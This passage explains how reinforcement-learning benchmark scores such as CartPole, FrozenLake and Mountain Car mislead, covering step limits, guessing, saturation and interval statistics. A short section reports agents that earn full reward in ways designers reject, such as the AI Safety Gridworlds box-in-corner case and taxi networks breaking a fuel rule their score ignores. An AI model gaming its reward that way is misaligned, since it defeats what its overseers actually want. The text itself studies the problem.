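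On less slippery ice, the penalty is large enough to reverse the order. In the version discussed earlier, a move goes as intended with probability 0.8 and to each side with probability 0.1. Without a step limit, the cautious policy succeeds there in 99.7% of episodes, but it now waits much longer for a useful slip. It takes 200 steps on average just to get from the start to square 9, and its SPL is under 0.11. The shortest-route policy succeeds in 73.4% of episodes, and its successful crossings take 7.4 steps on average. Its SPL is at least 0.734 × 6/7.4 ≈ 0.59, since the average of 6/*p* can't be lower than 6 divided by the average of *p*. Its SPL is therefore more than five times that of the cautious policy, even though it drowns in about a quarter of its episodes and the cautious policy almost never does. Someone with a tight deadline might agree with that ranking, but someone who has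 to replace the robot after each fall would not.

Researchers in navigation have found related faults in SPL (success weighted by path length). *Success Weighted by Completion Time* (2021) points out that the shortest path for a moving robot is often not the fastest, because tight turns take time, and that SPL does not penalise a robot for pausing. *ObjectNav Revisited* (2020) notes that a short path leaves less room for error than a long one, so SPL values can't be compared between sets of tasks with different path lengths.

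### What the 500-step limit hides in CartPole

CartPole avoids these problems because an episode's length equals its return, but both are capped at 500. An agent that would drop the pole on step 501 gets the same score as one that could balance it for thousands more steps. Statisticians call such scores *censored*, meaning that the true value is known only to be at least as large as the limit.

The average of censored episode lengths can hide how an agent fails. Suppose a researcher tests two agents for 80 episodes each, with a limit of 500 steps per episode. The first reaches the limit in 70 episodes and drops the pole at step 100 in the other 10. The second always fails at around step 450. Both agents average about 450 steps.

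```
first agent:   (70 × 500 + 10 × 100) / 80 = 450
second agent:  (80 × 450) / 80 = 450
```

The first agent probably fails from certain starting positions but is otherwise stable. The second is unstable everywhere, perhaps because it lets the cart drift slowly towards the end of the track. With a limit of 10,000 steps, the first agent's average could be as high as 8,762, while the second's would still be 450. Reporting the share of episodes that reached the original limit (87.5% for the first agent and 0% for the second) would have shown this difference without extra testing.

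Some real agents are like the first one. In *Discrete-to-Deep Supervised Policy Learning*, Kurniawan, Vamplew and colleagues (2020) raised the CartPole limit to 100,000 steps, or about 33 minutes of balancing. They trained ten agents with each of several methods, tested each agent from 100 starting positions, and published each agent's average episode length and number of full-length episodes. For the ten agents trained with their own method, the averages ranged from 12 to 100,000 steps.

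One of those ten agents averaged 96,004 steps and lasted the full 100,000 in 96 of its 100 tests. Those 96 tests account for 9,600,000 of its 9,600,404 steps, so the other four averaged 101. Under the usual 500-step limit, the agent would have averaged (96 × 500 + 404)/100 ≈ 484. A different agent averaged 1,098 steps, more than twice the usual maximum, because one of its tests lasted 100,000 steps. The other 99 averaged 99 steps, and with a 500-step limit its overall average would have been at most 103.

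These figures also show that extrapolating past the step limit is unreliable. If the risk of dropping the pole were the same at every step, dividing the total number of steps by the number of falls would estimate the average balancing time, even when the limit cuts some episodes short. For the agent with four early falls, the 500-step data would give 48,404/4 ≈ 12,100 steps, but the longer test shows that the true average is at least 96,004. The estimate is too low because the risk was concentrated at the start and was much lower afterwards than the formula assumes.

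An average of exactly 500 is less ambiguous, because it requires every episode to reach the limit. *Towards Real-time Control of a CartPole System on a Quantum Computer* (2026) required this of its agents over 100 episodes in a row and described it as near-perfect balancing. But when several agents reach the limit in every episode, their step counts can't show which is best or whether they differ at all. In *Model-based Offline Quantum Reinforcement Learning* (2024), seven of ten policies balanced the pole for 500 steps from all 100 random starts, and the paper calls all seven perfect.

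A longer limit doesn't always break the tie. Four of the agents that Kurniawan and colleagues tested reached 100,000 steps in all 100 tests. *Policy Gradient for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) separated two tied policies by disturbing the simulation instead. Both policies balanced the pole for 10,000 steps every time in the normal simulation. As the disturbance grew, one policy's success rate fell to zero, while the other still succeeded about half the time at the strongest disturbance.

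### Limits that flatter and limits that conceal

The CartPole limit hides how good the best agents are. In a task where the agent should finish quickly, a limit hides how bad the worst ones are. Mountain Car, the valley task mentioned earlier, is such a task: each step costs one point, so the return is minus the number of steps. Suppose one agent always gets out in 150 steps and another never does. Their combined average depends almost entirely on the limit:

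```
limit 200:     (150 + 200) / 2    = 175 steps
limit 500:     (150 + 500) / 2    = 325 steps
limit 10,000:  (150 + 10,000) / 2 = 5,075 steps
```

This is why, in the experiment by Patterson and colleagues described earlier, which used the same three limits, the short ones made the algorithm look better than it was. Early versions of Mountain Car had no limit, and learners typically needed a few thousand steps to get out of the valley in their first episode. OpenAI Gym later introduced the 200-step limit. Patterson and colleagues see this as making the problem easier to suit newer algorithms, because neural networks have trouble learning when every step brings the same reward. They advise setting the limit high enough that it ends an episode only when the agent is truly stuck.

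Step limits still vary between papers. *Understanding the effect of varying amounts of replay per step* (2023) raised the limit to 2,000 to avoid misleading results. *Algorithmic Guarantees for Distilling Supervised and Offline RL Datasets* (2025) kept 200, and *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search* (2026) tested its policies for up to 10,000 steps. Averages from these papers therefore can't be compared with one another. The shorter limits can also hide most of the learning. In *Reinforcement Learning with Random Time Horizons* (2025), the time an agent needed on a modified Mountain Car fell from about 10,000 steps to about 100 during training. With a 200-step limit, nearly all of that improvement would have appeared as a flat line at 200.

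Whether a time limit is a fault depends on the intended task. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish tasks that last a fixed time from tasks that should go on indefinitely, where the limit is only a convenience in training. They trained a simulated one-legged robot, Hopper, to travel as far as possible in 300 steps and let it observe how much time was left. It learned to throw itself forward just before the end. This is a good strategy for covering distance in 300 steps, but a robot that has to keep hopping would fall over. When they instead treated the limit as a convenience, robots trained in 200-step episodes learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours.

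Balancing a pole is naturally a task of the second kind. The standard CartPole agent doesn't observe the time, so it can't plan a sudden move for the last few steps, but it can still have a fault that takes more than ten seconds to show. A cart that drifts from the centre at 0.2 units per second is 2.0 units away at step 500, still inside the limit of 2.4. The agent gets the maximum score of 500 because the episode ends there, although the cart would leave the track at step 600.

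### Recovery, and measures of how well the pole is held

An agent may balance the pole for a long time because the start was easy. A standard CartPole episode begins with the pole within 2.9 degrees of vertical and almost no motion. An agent that keeps it there may never meet a pole that leans 10 degrees and is falling fast, so a score of 500 is weak evidence that the agent can recover from such a state. *Robust Optimization through Neuroevolution* (2018) notes, about a version with two poles, that an agent meets only some of the possible states during an episode. Its experiments therefore began each test with the cart and poles in widely varied positions. *Optimized Look-Ahead Tree Policies* (2012) trained policies for a related pendulum task from a single starting state and then tested them from others. The neural-network policies could do much worse after even a small change to the start.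 This is easy to test on the standard task because the Farama Foundation's software lets the user widen the range of starting values.

Step counts can be more informative if they measure something narrower than survival. Lange, Hafner and Riedmiller (2025), in *NFQ2.0*, trained an older algorithm on a physical cart and pole built from industrial parts. The pole starts hanging down, and the controller has to swing it up and then balance it. They used three main measures:

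- *n*, the number of steps until the pole first comes within 10 degrees of upright;
- *N*, the number of steps until it comes within 10 degrees and stays there;
- *e*∞, the average angle between the pole and the vertical once it is balancing.

Lower is better for all three measures. A policy can be quick at the swing-up and mediocre at balancing, or the reverse. Among the best policies from five training runs, the fastest raised the pole for good after 59 steps and then held it an average of 1.60 degrees from vertical. The steadiest took 70 steps but averaged 1.25 degrees. The two would have scored the same on survival time alone.

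The first tests lasted 400 steps, which is 20 seconds on this machine. Lange and colleagues then chose several policies saved at different points in one training run and tested each five more times, for up to 4,800 steps, or four minutes. These are the averages for three of them:

| Policy saved after | *n* (first upright) | *N* (upright for good) | *e*∞ (degrees) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 episodes | 70.4 | 75.6 | 1.68 |
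| 105 episodes | 70.4 | 844.8 | 1.48 |
| 134 episodes | 71.4 | 71.4 | 1.24 |

The policy saved after 105 episodes looked fine in its 400-step test, but in several of the longer tests it balanced the pole for a while and then dropped it. Only *N* reflects these falls. The policy's *n* is as good as that of the policy saved after 74 episodes, and its *e*∞ is better, because for a policy that settles late, *e*∞ is calculated from 20 steps after the pole is up for good, which leaves out any earlier fall. *N* also has a weakness, because "for good" can only mean until the end of the test. This policy's *N* looked normal after 400 steps, and only a longer test corrected it.

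Measures of time spent at the goal also need to be compared with a random policy's results. *Planning with Expected Free Energy in Learned World Models* (2026) changed Mountain Car so that the episode continues after the car reaches the goal, which allows the steps spent there to be counted. A policy that picked random full-power pushes and held each for ten steps reached the goal region in 72% of its episodes and spent 32% of all its steps there. The paper's own agent, which was trying to stop at the goal, spent 38% of its steps there in its tenth episode. Without the random policy's figure, that 38% might have been mistaken for evidence of control.

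## What a high score shows about a learning algorithm

Suppose a researcher trains a few agents on CartPole, finds that they all balance the pole for 500 steps, and concludes that the algorithm behind them is a good one. That conclusion relies on three premises:

- An agent can score well on the task only by learning.
- Better algorithms score higher on it than worse ones.
- An algorithm that does well on this task will also do well on others.

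### Solving CartPole by guessing

The most direct way to find out whether a task needs learning is to try it without learning. In *Analyzing Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Random Weight Guessing*, Oller, Glasmachers and Cuccu (2020) did this with CartPole and four other small control tasks. They gave a small neural network random weights, recorded its scores over 20 episodes, and moved on to a new network without ever adjusting a weight. They tested 10,000 networks of each of three designs: no hidden layer, one hidden layer of four units, and two such layers. This came to 600,000 episodes per task.

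In the older version of CartPole, which has a 200-step limit, over 3% of the networks without a hidden layer averaged above 195, which counted as a solution.

Anyone who kept drawing networks until one worked would not wait long. Let *p* be the probability that a random network solves the task, and *W* the average number of guesses needed. The first guess always costs one try, and with probability 1 − *p* it fails and the search is back where it started:

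```
W  = 1 + (1 − p)W
pW = 1
W  = 1/p ≈ 33   for p = 0.03
```

About half of all searches would succeed within 23 guesses and 95% within 100, since 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95. Testing 10,000 networks took Oller and colleagues 190 seconds on a 32-core machine, so 33 guesses would take about 0.6 seconds. (With a 500-step limit the search would probably take longer, because some of these networks would drop the pole after step 200.)

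The simplest network shows why guessing works. It has eight weights, four for each push, and it chooses the push with the larger weighted sum. Only the differences between the two sets of weights matter, so four numbers define its policy: push right if *a* × position + *b* × velocity + *c* × angle + *d* × angular velocity is above zero. Multiplying all four by the same positive number doesn't change the policy, so a network needs only the right signs and roughly the right proportions. In a standard textbook controller all four are positive, and one random network in 16 has those signs.

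An appendix to *Learning to Predict Without Looking Ahead* (2019) gives a mathematical reason for the same result. For a light pole that is close to vertical, the pole's motion separates from the cart's, and the controller has only two free numbers, *u*₁ and *u*₂. Suppose it sets the cart's acceleration to *u*₁θ + *u*₂θ̇, where θ is the pole's angle and θ̇ its angular velocity. With *g* for gravity and *L* for the pole's length, the pole then follows

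*L*θ̈ = *g*θ − (*u*₁θ + *u*₂θ̇) = −(*u*₁ − *g*)θ − *u*₂θ̇

This is the equation of a damped spring whenever *u*₁ is greater than *g* and *u*₂ is greater than zero. Every such pair brings the pole back upright, so a random search has a large range of working values to find.

In *A cartpole experiment benchmark for trainable controllers*, Geva and Sitte (1993) showed that a random search through a network's weights quickly finds controllers that work from a wide range of starting conditions. They concluded that finding a good controller does not prove that a training method is effective.

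Earlier sections defined the floor as the score from random actions, but networks with random weights can do much better. The blog post *The Difficulty of Cartpole* (2020) tested both. In 2,000 games with random pushes, the longest lasted 104 steps. Of 2,000 untrained networks, 50 (2.5%) played a perfect 200-step game. An untrained network always gives the same push in the same state, and some of these randomly chosen rules happen to work well. Beating random actions is therefore a low bar in CartPole, and a fair comparison would also include random networks. Patterson and colleagues list leaving out very simple baselines among the common errors in the field.

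An agent trained on CartPole may have learned, but its final score is evidence of the algorithm's learning ability only if the algorithm reached that score with less experience than guessing needs. Guessing takes about 670 episodes if each guessed network is tested for 20 episodes, and far fewer if a bad network is dropped the first time the pole falls.

Some other small tasks are harder to solve by guessing. Guessing never reached the thresholds that Oller and colleagues list for Mountain Car, Acrobot (swinging up a two-part arm) or Pendulum. Guessing whole policies is also a very slow way to find a best one on the slippery 4x4 lake. With no step limit, exactly six of the 4,194,304 fixed policies reach the ceiling of 14/17, so a guesser would need 4,194,304/6 ≈ 699,000 tries on average. The six share the arrows shown earlier on nine squares and differ only on the start square, where left,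 down and right all work, and on square 6, where left and right both work. A computer given the rules can still find a best policy in a moment, as the earlier calculation did, so the lake requires learning only if the agent isn't given the rules.

### Policies written by language models

Another way to get a high score without training is to have a language model write the network's weights as a list of numbers. In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) gave Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5 the source code of CartPole and a network whose 4,610 weights were all set to zero. The model had to fill in the weights in a single reply, with no tools or test runs. It did this three times, and all three networks balanced the pole for 500 steps in every one of 100 test episodes.

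Each network used six non-zero numbers. Together they implement a known controller, which pushes according to the sign of

1.0 × position + 1.7 × velocity + 19 × angle + 3.5 × angular velocity

For comparison, Kundu trained a network of the same shape with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used learning algorithm:

| Source of the CartPole policy | Average steps |
|---|---|
| Random actions | 22.5 |
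| PPO, after 100,000 training steps | 495.3 |
| PPO, after 1 million | 275.7 |
| PPO, after 5 million | 500 |
| Written by the language model, three attempts | 500, 500, 500 |

The same procedure worked less well on Acrobot, where the model apparently had no good formula to use. The model's best network took about 173 steps to swing the arm up, while a PPO agent took 91 after 100,000 training steps. One of the model's three attempts ran out of room before producing an answer.

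*Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026) tested two language models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro, on three environments: the frozen lake; Transporter, in which a taxi delivers passengers and has to refuel; and Stock Market, a simplified trading task. Each model received the full rules and wrote a policy network three times per environment, for 18 runs in total. All 18 networks reached the best possible probability of success at the first step, before the models received any feedback on performance.

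Gross gives the lake's optimum as 0.822, slightly below 14/17 ≈ 0.8235, because the probability of moving as intended is rounded from 1/3 to 0.33. With 0.33 for the intended direction and 0.335 for each side, the earlier equations give 0.8222.

These results are not unusual. Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026), in *WeightBench*, tested several language models on 42 tasks of this general kind and found that the strongest can write working control policies without running them. But all of these models had read the rules, which a reinforcement learning agent is not given, and Kundu and Gross both note that a model may be recalling a solution from its training data. The success of random guessing is stronger evidence against CartPole as a test of learning, because random guessing, like a learning algorithm, gets no information except the scores.

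### Ties at the ceiling

A score is *saturated* when all the methods being compared reach the maximum, or come too close to it to be told apart. CartPole is an extreme case. On the 200-step version, the untrained network at the 99.9th percentile averaged exactly 200 in each of Oller and colleagues' three designs. So roughly ten or more in every 10,000 untrained networks had perfect scores, which no algorithm could have beaten. The 500-step limit has the same effect at a higher score.

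FrozenLake's maximum score is lower but also fixed. The hypothetical Q-learning agents described earlier were already within about one percentage point of it, so even a much better algorithm could improve on them only by about that much.

A tie at the maximum score does not show that two methods are equally good. Gross's two language models tied in all three environments but differed on other measures. Kimi-K3.1-Pro's first networks chose an optimal action in 98.9% of states, and its runs took an average of 2.1 calls to the model. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the figures were 86.5% and 3.6 calls. Two of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's taxi networks chose an optimal action in only 39% of states and still completed both jobs every time, because their mistakes were in states that did not affect the result.

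Scores can also bunch at the bottom. Kundu's PPO agent for Mountain Car scored −200 in all three tests during training, the kind of result that a 200-step limit produces. A task can distinguish between algorithms only while some of them score between the extremes, and for CartPole that happens mainly early in training. The number of training steps an algorithm needs to reach a good CartPole score is therefore more useful for comparison than its final score.

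### A map learned by heart

The map of the standard lake never changes, so an agent can memorise one action for each square without observing where the holes are.

The mirror image of the standard map shows how little such a policy contains. Reflecting the map along the diagonal from the start to the goal gives:

```
S F F H
F H F F
F F F F
F H H G
```

By symmetry, this lake is exactly as hard as the original, and the highest possible success rate is again 14/17. But the best policy for the original has a success rate of zero here. On square 9 that policy chooses down, where there is now a hole. On square 10 it chooses left, and because the player never moves opposite to the chosen direction, it can't cross to square 11, which now leads to the goal. The policy also chooses left on square 6, so the player can't take the other route, through the right-hand end of the second row. It moves among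 eight squares until it falls into a hole.

A failure like this shows a limit of the learned policy, but not necessarily of the algorithm, because Q-learning would solve the mirror-image lake if it started again from an empty table. A score on one fixed map doesn't show whether a trained agent can handle a new map or whether the algorithm can learn one.

Random maps can test the agent. In *Experiential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), each lake is two to nine squares on a side, with a randomly placed start and goal and its own density of holes. *RL + Transformer = A General-Purpose Problem Solver* (2025) trained a language model on data from 250 versions of the lake and tested it on new maps. The model could not see the map and had to work it out by moving around. Its reward on the new maps rose by about 900% as it gained experience, although that percentage depends heavily on how low the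 reward started. The best possible score also varies between random maps, so an average over them is hard to interpret unless the tester calculates that score for each one.

Training on many maps does not by itself prevent memorising. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) trained agents on randomly generated mazes with sides of 3 to 25 squares, where the agent saw only the nine-by-nine patch around it. Even after training on 20,000 mazes, agents did clearly worse on new ones. The test maps therefore have to be separate from the training maps. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) compared network weights written by language models with weights the same network learned from a few example levels. The written weights did better on new levels of unpublished games. The language models had each game's source code, which contains rules that the example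 levels did not reveal.

Changing the physical constants in CartPole tests generalization much as changing the map does in a grid world. *Dynamics Generalization via Information Bottleneck in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) tested agents with push forces from 1 to 40 and pole lengths from 0.1 to 1.7, and then with forces of 80 and 160 and poles up to 6.8 long. An agent whose network could pass on only a limited amount of information about its observations scored above 195 at every extreme setting. This wide transfer may be partly due to the task, since a controller that needs only the right signs and rough proportions should work despite large changes in the physics.

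### From one task to another

The third premise is about algorithms, so testing it means running the same algorithm on tasks that require different abilities. Osband, Doron and colleagues (2019) built bsuite, a collection of small tasks for this purpose, which they describe in *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning*. They file CartPole under "basic learning", the general competence they expect of every agent. Other tasks isolate a single ability and come in a range of sizes, so a tester can see where an algorithm starts to fail.

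In the memory task, the agent sees a signal at the first step, walks down a corridor of *N* steps and then must choose the direction that matches the signal. In the exploration task, Deep Sea, the agent starts at the top left of an *N* × *N* grid and drops one row per step. It earns a reward of 1 only if it moves right at every step, and each move right incurs a small penalty. An agent that moves at random finds the reward with probability 1/2ᴺ, which is one in 1,024 for *N* = 10 and about one in 10¹⁵ for *N* = 50. On FrozenLake's standard 4 × 4 map, an agent that moves at random reaches the goal about once in 72 episodes, so FrozenLake hardly tests exploration.

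Osband and colleagues ran DQN, a version of Q-learning that replaces the table with a neural network. It did well on the basic tasks and extremely poorly on memory and exploration. In the corridor it learned nothing beyond a length of one, because its network cannot store the signal. An algorithm with a recurrent network, which carries information from step to step, succeeded at lengths up to 30, exactly the number of steps its training procedure looked back, and performed at chance beyond that. It did worse than DQN on most other tasks.

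The ranking of these two algorithms therefore depends on the task, and CartPole scores don't reveal DQN's weakness. The four quantities the agent observes in CartPole include the velocities of the cart and the pole, so it doesn't need to remember earlier observations. It doesn't need memory on the lake either, because the best move depends only on the current square.

### Behaviour the score does not measure

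An agent can also earn a perfect score in a way its designer would not accept. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) studied this in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of small grid tasks that give the agent a reward and keep a separate safety score hidden from it. In one task, the agent reaches the goal fastest by pushing a box into a corner, where it stays for good, and only the hidden score penalizes this.

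In Gross's recent taxi experiment, what the score leaves out can be calculated exactly. Six networks completed two delivery jobs with probability 1. Gross then checked them against a rule that the language models had not been told, that the taxi must never carry a passenger with fewer than four units of fuel. Four networks were certain to follow the rule and two were certain to break it. When Gross extended the task to three jobs, four networks always completed the third and two never did. These failures occurred only after the second job, where the original test had stopped.

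When Gross told the models about the fuel rule, raising the share of states in which a network chose an optimal action could make it worse at following the rule. One new network was certain to follow the rule, although it chose an optimal action in only 37.9% of states. The language model then corrected it using a list of its mistakes, which raised the figure to 98.4%, but the corrected network failed to meet the requirement in every episode. Its few remaining errors were in states that the taxi reached. Another round of feedback, this time based on the exact check, repaired the network.

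### What small tasks are good for

Patterson and colleagues regard small simulations as more useful for sanity checks than for ranking algorithms by their scores. They point out that a benchmark is a point of reference. Because researchers know what good performance on CartPole or Mountain Car looks like, a clearly worse result is a sign that something is wrong with the algorithm or its code.

A sanity check is informative mainly when an algorithm fails it. Suppose that half of all new implementations are sound, that a sound one solves CartPole 95% of the time, and that a faulty one still solves it 30% of the time because the task is so easy. These numbers are invented, but they give:

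```
sound, given a pass:  0.95 / (0.95 + 0.30) = 0.76
sound, given a fail:  0.05 / (0.05 + 0.70) ≈ 0.07
```

A pass raises the probability that the implementation is sound from 50% to 76%. A fail reduces it to 7%.

Mountain Car is decades old and has only two observed quantities, but it still exposes room for improvement in DQN, an algorithm that became famous for playing Atari games. Patterson and colleagues note that an older method, Sarsa with a simple hand-built state representation, finds a good policy in about a dozen episodes. DQN learns much more slowly, settles on a worse policy and is less stable.

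Patterson and colleagues also recommend *diagnostic* tasks, which a researcher designs around one specific problem. Their classic example is Baird's counterexample, a seven-state task on which a standard learning rule diverges when it learns from the actions of a different policy. Researchers know the expected outcome in advance, so they can learn from a surprise. In theory, one later algorithm should converge on this task, but in practice its estimates vary so much that it converges very poorly. Bsuite's corridor and Deep Sea follow the same idea. They are also cheap to run. In August 2019, a full bsuite evaluation of DQN cost less than six dollars.

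### Experiments that ask why

In *Position: Benchmarking is Limited in Reinforcement Learning Research*, Jordan, White and colleagues (2024) argue that a benchmark can show which algorithm did well but not why, and that ranking algorithms reliably often takes too much computation. They want more "scientific testing", meaning controlled experiments on how an algorithm works. They found benchmark comparisons in 131 (91%) of 144 non-theoretical reinforcement learning papers from the 2022 NeurIPS machine learning conference, and explanatory experiments in 51 (35%).

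Their own example uses a grid not much more complicated than the lake. It has four rooms and two goals, one worth 5 points and 10 steps away, the other worth 10 points and 17 steps away. With probability 1/3, the agent moves as if it had chosen one of the other three actions. Jordan and colleagues compared two ways of encouraging exploration. One gives the agent a bonus for actions it has rarely tried, and the other starts each episode in a state it has rarely visited. They asked whether these methods improve the policy everywhere or only in the states the agent normally passes through.

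The usual score measures only the return from the start state, so it can't show whether an agent has learned to act well from other states. Jordan and colleagues calculated how far each agent's values were from the best achievable values across all states, over 100 runs per method. The exploration methods, especially those that changed the starting state, improved the policy over a larger part of the grid. No method came close to the best values in every state. Jordan and colleagues suspect that a fixed step size was part of the cause, which a further experiment could check.

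An explanation found on a small grid, like a high score, may not carry over to large tasks, particularly when a neural network replaces the table. Jordan and colleagues accept this and still see a use for benchmarks in checking that an idea works outside the controlled experiment. But an explanation can at least be tested on other tasks, whereas a higher average return on the grid gives no specific prediction to test. For example, if starting in rarely visited states improves the policy in the rest of the grid, researchers can check whether it does the same in another task.

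FrozenLake suits experiments of this kind because the best value of every square is known exactly. A researcher can therefore see where an agent chooses badly, when during training it gets each square right, and whether a change to the algorithm helped for the expected reason.

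## Test episodes and trained agents: two sources of chance

Researchers use success rates from a few trained agents to judge both those agents and the algorithm that produced them. Someone who plans to use a particular agent can learn more about it by testing it for more episodes. But running the algorithm again produces a new agent, so anyone who plans to do that has to train more agents to find out how much they differ.

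If an agent's true success rate is *p*, its measured success rate over *m* independent test episodes has a *standard error*, or typical distance from the true rate, of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*m*). The error is largest at *p* = 0.5, where it is 11.2 percentage points for 20 episodes, 5 for 100 and 1.6 for 1,000. *WATERFALL* (2026), which presents a system for designing reward functions automatically, used 1,000 test episodes per agent wherever the simulation was fast enough, to keep the error to about 1.6 points or less.

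A single test can make an agent look better than it is. In the first tests by Lange and colleagues, the fastest policy raised the pole in 59 steps, but in later tests it averaged 70.4 steps and lost much of its lead over the other policies. More testing was the right remedy in this case because the question was which of several existing policies to use.

### The variance of an average success rate

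Suppose a researcher trains *n* agents with one algorithm and tests each for *m* episodes. The agents' true success rates vary around the algorithm's average, with variance σ_B² (B for "between agents"). Each agent's results also vary, because some episodes succeed and others fail. A single episode's result has variance *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the agent's true success rate. The average of *p*(1 − *p*) over the algorithm's agents is σ_W² (W for "within agents").

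An agent's score is its true rate plus a test error. The errors are unrelated to the true rates, so the variances add, and averaging over *n* independent agents divides the total by *n*:

```
one agent's score:     σ_B² + σ_W²/m
average of n agents:   σ_B²/n + σ_W²/(nm)
```

Extra test episodes shrink only σ_W²/(*nm*). They don't change σ_B²/*n*, because they just measure the same *n* agents more exactly. If three agents happen to be better than most that the algorithm produces, their average will be too high for the algorithm even if it is measured perfectly. Training more agents shrinks both terms. On ice that isn't slippery, a deterministic policy has no within-agent variance, so only the σ_B²/*n* term remains.

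Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026), in *The FID Lottery*, measured both kinds of variation in image generators. They trained 25 networks with identical settings and different seeds, and scored ten sets of images from each. The average score was 34.7, with a standard deviation of 0.14 between image sets from the same network and 0.44 between the networks' own averages. Ten times as much sampling from one network would cut the 0.14 to about 0.04 but leave the 0.44 unchanged.

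The gap can be much wider when tests are long. *Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports results from five trials, each with 10,000 simulated journeys of tiny robots through blood vessels. In one setting, the five average scores for keeping clear of obstacles ranged from 5.80 to 5.99, with a standard deviation of 0.07. Individual journeys had a standard deviation of about 0.19, so the standard error of each average was 0.19/√10,000 ≈ 0.002. The standard deviation of the averages is about 35 times this standard error, which makes sense if each trial used a separately trained policy. Test noise accounts for so little of the spread that another 10,000 journeys per trial would hardly change it.

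Some tests have a third source of chance. Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, trained 30 agents of each of two designs to find a red ball in small grid worlds, tested them all on the same 64 maps, and repeated each test three times. For the simpler design, the variances per episode were 0.0032 between agents, 0.0184 for agents finding different maps easy, and 0.1313 for repeated tests on one map. An agent's score from one pass over the maps therefore varies like this:

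```
one pass:         0.0032 + (0.0184 + 0.1313)/64 = 0.0055,  SD 7.4 points
endless passes:   0.0032 + 0.0184/64            = 0.0035,  SD 5.9 points
```

Test noise accounts for 37% of the variance in the first line, and the rest is real differences between the agents on these maps. Some maps were also harder than others for every agent, and this difference in difficulty has a variance of 0.0911. A claim about maps in general therefore has a further standard error of √(0.0911/64) ≈ 3.8 points. Adding more agents or passes would not reduce this error, because all the agents share the same 64 maps. The error applies to randomly generated lakes but not to the standard frozen lake, which has only one map.

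### Three agents on a modified CartPole

Hou, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence of Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, tested an algorithm whose agents must discover what kind of action a task accepts. An agent generates a string of bytes, a decoder turns it into a number or a list, and the task either executes the result or rejects it. For each of three tasks, they trained three agents, with seeds 3, 4 and 5, stopping each run once 16 of the latest 20 episodes had succeeded. They then froze each agent and tested it for 20 new episodes. The three CartPole agents succeeded in 6, 14 and 9 of their 20 test episodes.

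This version of CartPole is different from the standard one:

| | Standard CartPole-v1 | Hou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Action | push left or right with a fixed force | any force up to a million newtons either way |
| Starting angle of the pole | within 2.9 degrees of vertical | within 10 degrees |
| Invalid action | not applicable | the simulation waits for another attempt |
| Reported result | number of steps | share of episodes that reach 500 steps |

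The pole still fails at 12 degrees, so some episodes start only two degrees from failure. Success rates on this version can't be compared with step counts on the standard task. The agents also sampled actions from their learned probabilities during the test, and each agent had its own 20 starting states. Some of the difference between 6 and 14 may come from easier starts or luckier action choices, which are both within-agent variation.

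Together the agents succeeded in 29 of 60 episodes, or 48%. The uncertainty of this figure depends on what it is meant to describe.

**The Wilson interval** treats the 60 episodes as the sample. It contains every success rate *p* for which the observed rate is at most 1.96 standard errors away, with the standard error calculated from *p* itself. For an observed rate *r* in *N* episodes and *z* = 1.96, solving for *p* gives:

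```
centre:       (r + z²/2N) / (1 + z²/N)
half-width:   z √(r(1 − r)/N + z²/4N²) / (1 + z²/N)

CartPole:     centre      (0.483 + 0.032) / 1.064 = 0.484
              half-width  1.96 × √(0.00416 + 0.00027) / 1.064 = 0.123
              interval    0.36 to 0.61
```

A simpler formula, *r* ± 1.96 √(*r*(1 − *r*)/*N*), gives nearly the same answer here but fails when *r* is near 0 or 1. For an agent that succeeds in all 20 episodes, the simpler formula gives an interval of zero width at 100%, whereas the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%.

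**The t interval** treats the three agents as the sample. It uses one number per agent, 0.30, 0.70 and 0.45, and their standard deviation *s*:

```
interval:         average ± t × s/√n

variance s²:      (0.183² + 0.217² + 0.033²) / 2 = 0.0408
s:                √0.0408 = 0.202
standard error:   0.202 / √3 = 0.117
CartPole:         0.483 ± 4.303 × 0.117 = −0.02 to 0.99
```

The multiplier *t* depends on the number of agents. Patterson and colleagues give 4.303 for three agents and 2.262 for ten, and *t* approaches 1.96 as the number grows. The multiplier is large for small samples because *s* is an estimate, and three values can easily lie close together by luck. Sun and colleagues used 1.96 with five or ten training runs. The correct multipliers are 2.776 for five runs and 2.262 for ten, so their intervals should be 42% and 15% wider, respectively.

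A success rate can't be negative, so the t interval for CartPole is cut off at 0 and runs to about 99%. The Wilson interval of 36% to 61% is a reasonable estimate of how often these three agents succeed on average, though it is slightly too wide because each agent contributed exactly 20 episodes. The t interval estimates the average success rate of all the agents the algorithm could produce, and three agents give almost no information about that average.

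Using the Wilson interval for the algorithm would be *pseudoreplication*, which means counting related observations as if they were independent. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, gives the example of a student who simulates a million network packets in one run and claims a sample of a million, even though there was only one independent run. Krishnamachari recommends summarising each independent run by one number and calculating the interval from those numbers, as the t interval does.

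### What more testing would have achieved

The variance formula can be used to estimate how much of the spread among the CartPole agents is test noise. Dividing by 19 instead of 20 corrects for estimating each agent's success rate from the same episodes:

```
test noise per agent:       (0.21 + 0.21 + 0.2475)/3 / 19 = 0.0117
between-agent variance:     0.0408 − 0.0117 = 0.0291,  SD 17 points

standard error as tested:   √(0.0408/3) = 0.117
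with endless testing:       √(0.0291/3) = 0.099
```

Even unlimited testing of these three agents would therefore reduce the standard error only from about 0.12 to 0.10. The table applies the same estimates to other designs. The estimates are rough because they come from only three agents, but they show how differently adding test episodes and training more agents affect the standard error.

| Agents trained | 20 test episodes each | 200 each | Endless testing |
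|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11.7 points | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| 10 | 6.4 | 5.5 | 5.4 |
| 30 | 3.7 | 3.2 | 3.1 |

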